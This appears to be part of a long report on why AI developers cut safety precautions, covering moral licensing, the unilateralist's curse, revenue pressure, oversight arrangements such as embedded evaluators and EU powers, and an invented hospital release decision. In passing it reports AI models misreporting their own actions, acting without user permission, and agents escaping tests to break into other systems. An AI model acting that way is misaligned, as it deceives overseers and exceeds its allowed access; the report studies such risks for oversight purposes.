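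Later analyses used statistical methods to estimate what the average would be if every experiment had been reported. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* applied two such methods, which produced quite different estimates, both well below the original figure. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* covers more studies and groups them by whether anyone was watching the participants.

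| Analysis | Evidence | Uncorrected effect | Corrected for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues (2015) | 91 studies, 7,397 people | 0.31 | – |
| *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* | Datasets from two earlier reviews | – | −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method |
| *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, all studies | 155 results, 21,770 people | 0.21 | about 0 |
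| The same, nobody watching | 70 results, 15,313 people | 0.13 | about 0 |
| The same, someone openly watching | 11 results, 546 people | 0.65 | 0.51 |

So there is little reason to think that a good deed makes people behave worse in private. It may do so when someone is watching, perhaps because the deed has already earned the observer's good opinion. This finding might apply to frontier developers, who have a large audience. However, it rests on only 546 people, the plausible range for the corrected effect runs from 0 to 0.79, and a student watched by an experimenter is a poor model of a company facing the press.

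The good deeds in these experiments were also moral ones, such as helping or refusing to discriminate. Proving a theorem is impressive, but few people would call it virtuous. If licensing affects AI companies at all, their safety work is the more likely source. Staff who are proud to work at the careful company may find it easier to believe that one skipped test doesn't matter.

#### Evidence from companies

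In *License to Ill*, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) looked for moral licensing in the records of 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had done more good in areas such as their treatment of employees and communities tended to do more harm in such areas later. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a point of displaying moral character in public.

This is the most direct evidence that licensing happens in organizations, but it is limited. The sample is small, and companies were not randomly assigned to do good. A company that expects a scandal might start a charity beforehand, and a company that attracts a lot of attention will have more of both its good and bad conduct on record. The result is a reason to check whether a developer with a good safety reputation is still taking its precautions, but not to presume that it isn't.

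Nobody seems to have tested any AI developer for licensing, outcome bias or complacency after near misses. A researcher with access to a company's records could compare the risk estimates that staff wrote before and after harmless incidents, and check whether the company spent less time testing its next release after a success.

### Admiring the work and judging the conduct

The public can also be lenient. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes earlier findings that people condemn a hit-and-run or an affair less if they know the culprit has helped the homeless, and that employees tolerate more abuse from a boss who has behaved well before. These judgments follow the leniency claim and share its weakness, since helping homeless people is no evidence that someone drives carefully.

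Amit Bhattacharjee, Jonathan Berman and Americus Reed (2013) identified another way of coping with talented wrongdoers, which they called moral decoupling. A fan who learns that a great athlete cheated on his wife could rationalize by telling herself that affairs aren't so bad, or decouple by admitting that he behaved badly and admiring his play anyway. In their experiments, consumers found decoupling easier to justify than rationalizing because it didn't require them to condone the wrongdoing. Decoupling was easier when the wrongdoing had little to do with the performance, so people could set aside an affair more easily than the use of performance-enhancing drugs.

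These were individuals thinking about public figures, but the distinction applies fairly easily to companies. Someone can marvel at the Navier–Stokes proof and still think that OpenAI should have monitored its hacking test. Decoupling of this kind is fine as long as the person does judge the conduct and doesn't just stop thinking about it. An investor or customer who says "that's a separate matter" and never returns to it has excused the company, just as someone who calls the lapse harmless has.

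Decoupling also creates a problem for anyone who cites achievements to defend a shortcut. If the shortcut contributed nothing, people can freely admire the achievement, but it gives them no reason to approve of the shortcut. If the shortcut did contribute, the achievement resembles a record set on drugs, and the people who bore the risk can fairly ask what the company would have achieved without it.

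## Who may decide that a risk is worth taking

Before a release, usually only the developer has the figures needed to judge the risk. It estimates how much good an early release would do, how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and it profits if those estimates favor release. Even honest people can make serious errors in that position. The comparison of benefit and harm set out earlier contains six quantities. If a company overstates each of the four benefit figures by half and understates each of the two harm figures by a third, no single figure looks outrageous, but the ratio of benefit to harm comes out about 11 times too high. That error would exceed the tenfold margin that Saunders suggested.

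Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" and conclude that staying in the race requires cutting a test a little short.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers would take too many risks even if none of them cared about money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. Each party wants what is best for all and judges the step honestly, but with some error. A harmful step will be taken if even one party wrongly judges it to be beneficial. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky,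 but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

If each of N parties has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose six developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step worthwhile. The chance that all six refrain is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 47%. With 12 equally careful developers, it would be 72%.

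The formula assumes that the parties' mistakes are independent. AI developers hire from the same small group of people and read the same papers, so they probably share some mistakes. If they shared all of them, the chance would be only 10%, but then consulting one another wouldn't help. The model also assumes that the harm is the same whoever acts. This is roughly true of publishing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), because anyone can then copy them. It is less true of unmonitored hacking tests, where each developer's agents are a separate danger.

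#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they still disagree, each can allow for the curse in its own judgment. A developer that is alone in thinking a step is safe should ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic of the group. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a party should act only if acting looks better than doing nothing by about half the size of a typical error when there are two parties, and by a full typical error when there are four.

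The parties can also defer to an existing law or a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each might act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias toward action, though nobody would accept it. American microbiologists chose to decide together in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could agree on safety rules at a conference the next year.

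Voting helps a great deal if the voters' mistakes are independent. The table shows how often six developers would take a harmful step under each arrangement, with at least four votes needed to approve it.

| Chance that each developer wrongly approves | At least one acts alone | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 95% | 18% |

A company with money at stake might belong in the second or third row. A vote among such companies is much safer than letting each decide alone, but it leaves out everyone else the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues add that counting only the votes of those able to act may skew the result, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to take it.

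#### When deference blocks good acts

A rule against acting alone can also stop people from doing good. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak, so deferring to them would have kept him quiet. Giving every party a veto can also prevent good outcomes, because one party's mistake is enough to block a beneficial step. If each of six developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a step harmful, requiring all six to agree blocks it 47% of the time.

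Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history might not have gone better if everyone had deferred to others. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a major concession, since much progress came from people who faced opposition in their own time. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the problem mostly affects people who ignore the possibility that they are wrong.

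The objection has less force for safety shortcuts. Ellsberg risked prison, whereas a developer usually profits from acting first, and investors do little to discourage it. Wrongly taking a shortcut may also do permanent damage, while wrongly deferring to others usually delays a model by some weeks.

### Revenue and share offerings

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing quickly to meet its commitments. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf pointed out, and an unexpected delay to a major model could lower the share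 price. But an offering usefully shows investors risks and commitments that the company might otherwise keep private.

OpenAI faces similar pressure. In November 2026 California sued it, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has yet to prove these allegations, but OpenAI has itself acknowledged the commercial pressure. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that when OpenAI called for common limits on AI development, it cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause.

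A conflict of interest doesn't always produce a bad decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes pushed ahead without asking the user for permission (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder to scrap a model that customers loved and only the testers distrusted.

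### Who can stop a release

Developers and governments have introduced several arrangements that shift some of the judgment about risk away from the developer. Most give outsiders more information but leave the final decision with the developer.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main evidence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer's managers, sometimes overseen by its board | Arguments and tests prepared by staff | Yes, but the developer holds it |
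| Criteria set in advance | The developer, which also writes the criteria | Tests of what the model can do | Yes, until the developer changes them |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Whatever records, models and staff the evaluators can reach | None, but they can publish |
| White House accord | The developer | Reports from its safety team and outside auditors | None |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Its own evaluation of the model | It can restrict access to the EU market |

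#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Because the writers have to spell out each claim and its support, a critic can look for the weak step, such as OpenAI's assumption in September that its model couldn't reach the internet.

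Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but only part of the method. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced dangers throughout development, not just because planes didn't crash in tests. Many AI safety cases, by contrast, start from a finished model and conclude that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. By that stage the developer has spent the money and wants to release the model. The result can be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision someone has already made.

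A safety case can also suggest that its writers understand the system better than they do. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that staff under time pressure may use AI to produce coherent documents that nobody really understands. They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, predict how the system will behave and identify what they don't understand. They worked through the method with a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried it on real decision-makers.

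According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under the company's 2025 rules, the advisory group only makes recommendations and management decides. A board committee is less directly involved in sales than management, but it is still part of the organization that wants to release the model.

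#### Acceptance criteria set in advance

An acceptance criterion is a limit on how much risk is tolerable. Engineers might require that no single failure can cause a death. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, an organization sets its criteria at the planning stage, before it analyzes the risk. A company that sets the limit before it sees the test results can't choose a limit to suit them.

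OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with High capability in an area such as biology or hacking to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model with Critical capability needs them during development too. These thresholds are useful, but OpenAI still has to decide what "sufficiently" means after it has built the model. A full criterion would state a limit, such as "no release if the estimated chance of causing 1,000 deaths exceeds 1 in 100,000." Such estimates would be rough, but anyone could see if the company changed the limit.

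OpenAI proposed on November 30 that all leading developers adopt common thresholds. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Common thresholds would help with the unilateralist's curse, because one optimistic company could no longer decide for everyone, but they would do less about conflicts of interest if only the developers set them.

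#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, the nonprofit that had helped analyze the Hugging Face attack, had begun embedded work at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what it had to remove.

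Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in the lowest of three tiers do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in that tier, although an independent opinion would be especially valuable on that subject. Some of the findings could help an attacker, which is a good reason to check them before publication. That would justify redactions, but not a general right to withhold approval.

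Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas METR works for itself and was chosen by Anthropic.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's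 own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement guards against publishing rumors, but it also protects OpenAI when employees know something damaging that they can't document.

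Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who contacts it and isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot isn't what Altman promised, though OpenAI's reply may be a fair defense of it as a pilot.

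Good access is also of little use without enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong or left out key details. OpenAI had another model ready within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a four-month assessment could easily describe a model that customers have stopped using. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) says that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but bad for people deciding whether to use the model in the meantime.

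Outside assessment can still work under such limits. In early 2026, METR examined the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of any such report need a statement like that because they can't see what is missing.

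#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

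The accord is voluntary and gives auditors no power to delay a release. Under its timetable, companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are settled. Still, the public can check whether companies meet the deadlines, and ITPro notes that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its assessors. Having to explain a missed deadline puts some pressure on a company, though much less than a fine would.

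#### The European Union's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). No other arrangement described here lets an outsider stop a release against the developer's wishes. A company might accept a fine of 3% of turnover, about 11 days' sales, to release a model a month early, but losing the European market would be much more serious.

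Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over AI agents that had escaped tests and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that such tests fall under the law's exemption for research. If they are right, the Commission can keep a model off the European market but can't make a developer monitor it before release, when the worst known break-ins occurred. The Commission's officials don't profit from a release, but they may be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster and might never notice a benefit they had delayed.

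### When a departure might be acceptable

Six conditions for departing from a precaution recur in these arrangements and in the medical and legal rules discussed earlier, although none of them contains all six:

1. Necessity: the precaution really does stand in the way of something important.
2. Proportion: the expected benefit exceeds the added risk by a comfortable margin.
3. No safer route: the developer can't get most of the benefit in a less dangerous way.
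4. Disclosure: the developer announces what it is leaving out, and why, before it acts.
5. Outside confirmation: someone with no stake in the release checks the evidence and the estimates.
6. Reversibility: the developer can stop and undo most of what it has done if it turns out to be wrong.

The last two matter most when a company is judging its own case, because they limit the damage if its sincere estimates are wrong. Reversibility is also the hardest to satisfy, since withdrawing a model does not undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it.

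#### An invented release decision

Suppose criminals are breaking into hospital computers through a common kind of software flaw, and hospitals are losing $50 million a week. A developer has a model that finds and repairs such flaws. The developer has promised to spend seven weeks testing whether outsiders could get around the model's safeguards and use it for attacks. After two weeks, the head of sales proposes releasing the model to everyone.

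Five weeks of tests remain, but the company would spend one of them waiting for testers, which it can avoid by hiring a second team. If it does, a shortcut would get the model to the hospitals only four weeks sooner, so the benefit of the shortcut is four weeks of repairs.

The sales team estimates that half the hospitals would install the model and that it would prevent 40% of their losses, saving $10 million a week, or $40 million over four weeks. The team puts the added chance of serious misuse at 1% and the damage at $2 billion. The expected cost is therefore $20 million, so on these figures the release's expected benefit is twice its expected cost.

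An embedded evaluator who owns no shares in the company then checks the estimates. She finds that a rival's fully tested tool would prevent half of the same losses, which reduces the benefit to $20 million. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguards have a serious gap, a 60% chance that the remaining tests would find it, and a 25% chance that criminals would exploit it if nobody fixed it. Multiplying these gives an added risk of 1.5%, or an expected loss of $30 million. Neither of the sales team's mistakes was absurd, but both favored release, and correcting them makes the expected loss larger than the benefit.

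The developer next considers giving the model only to security staff at 200 large hospitals, which suffer most of the losses, and running it on the developer's own servers with monitoring. The evaluator agrees that this would keep 80% of the benefit and remove 95% of the added risk.

| Option | Benefit compared with waiting | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the tests first | none | none |
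| Release to everyone now | $20 million | $30 million |
| Release to 200 hospitals now | $16 million | $1.5 million |

The limited release meets even a tenfold margin. The developer still has to address its promise, so before giving anyone access it publishes a list of the unfinished tests, the evaluator's figures and its reasons. It also asks each hospital whether it wants to take part. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, staff can cut off access within an hour, which would be impossible if the developer had published the weights.

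A board committee whose pay doesn't depend on the release makes the decision. Since no law gives the evaluator a veto, the committee has promised in writing not to go ahead without her agreement. It also decides in advance that access will stop if anyone gets around the safeguards. She agrees, and the hospitals start using the model.

Two weeks later, the testers find a gap in the safeguards. The company cuts off access that afternoon, repairs the gap in six days and lets the hospitals back in. The general release happens a week late. The gap doesn't show that the committee decided badly, because the evaluator had allowed for a 10% chance of one.

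The answer would be different if the unfinished tests covered biological weapons. Suppose the limited release carried the same 0.075% added risk, but of an attack that killed 100,000 people. That amounts to 75 expected deaths, while $16 million is equivalent to fewer than two lives at the values American regulators place on a life. The hospitals would then have to rely on the rival's tool until the company finished its tests.
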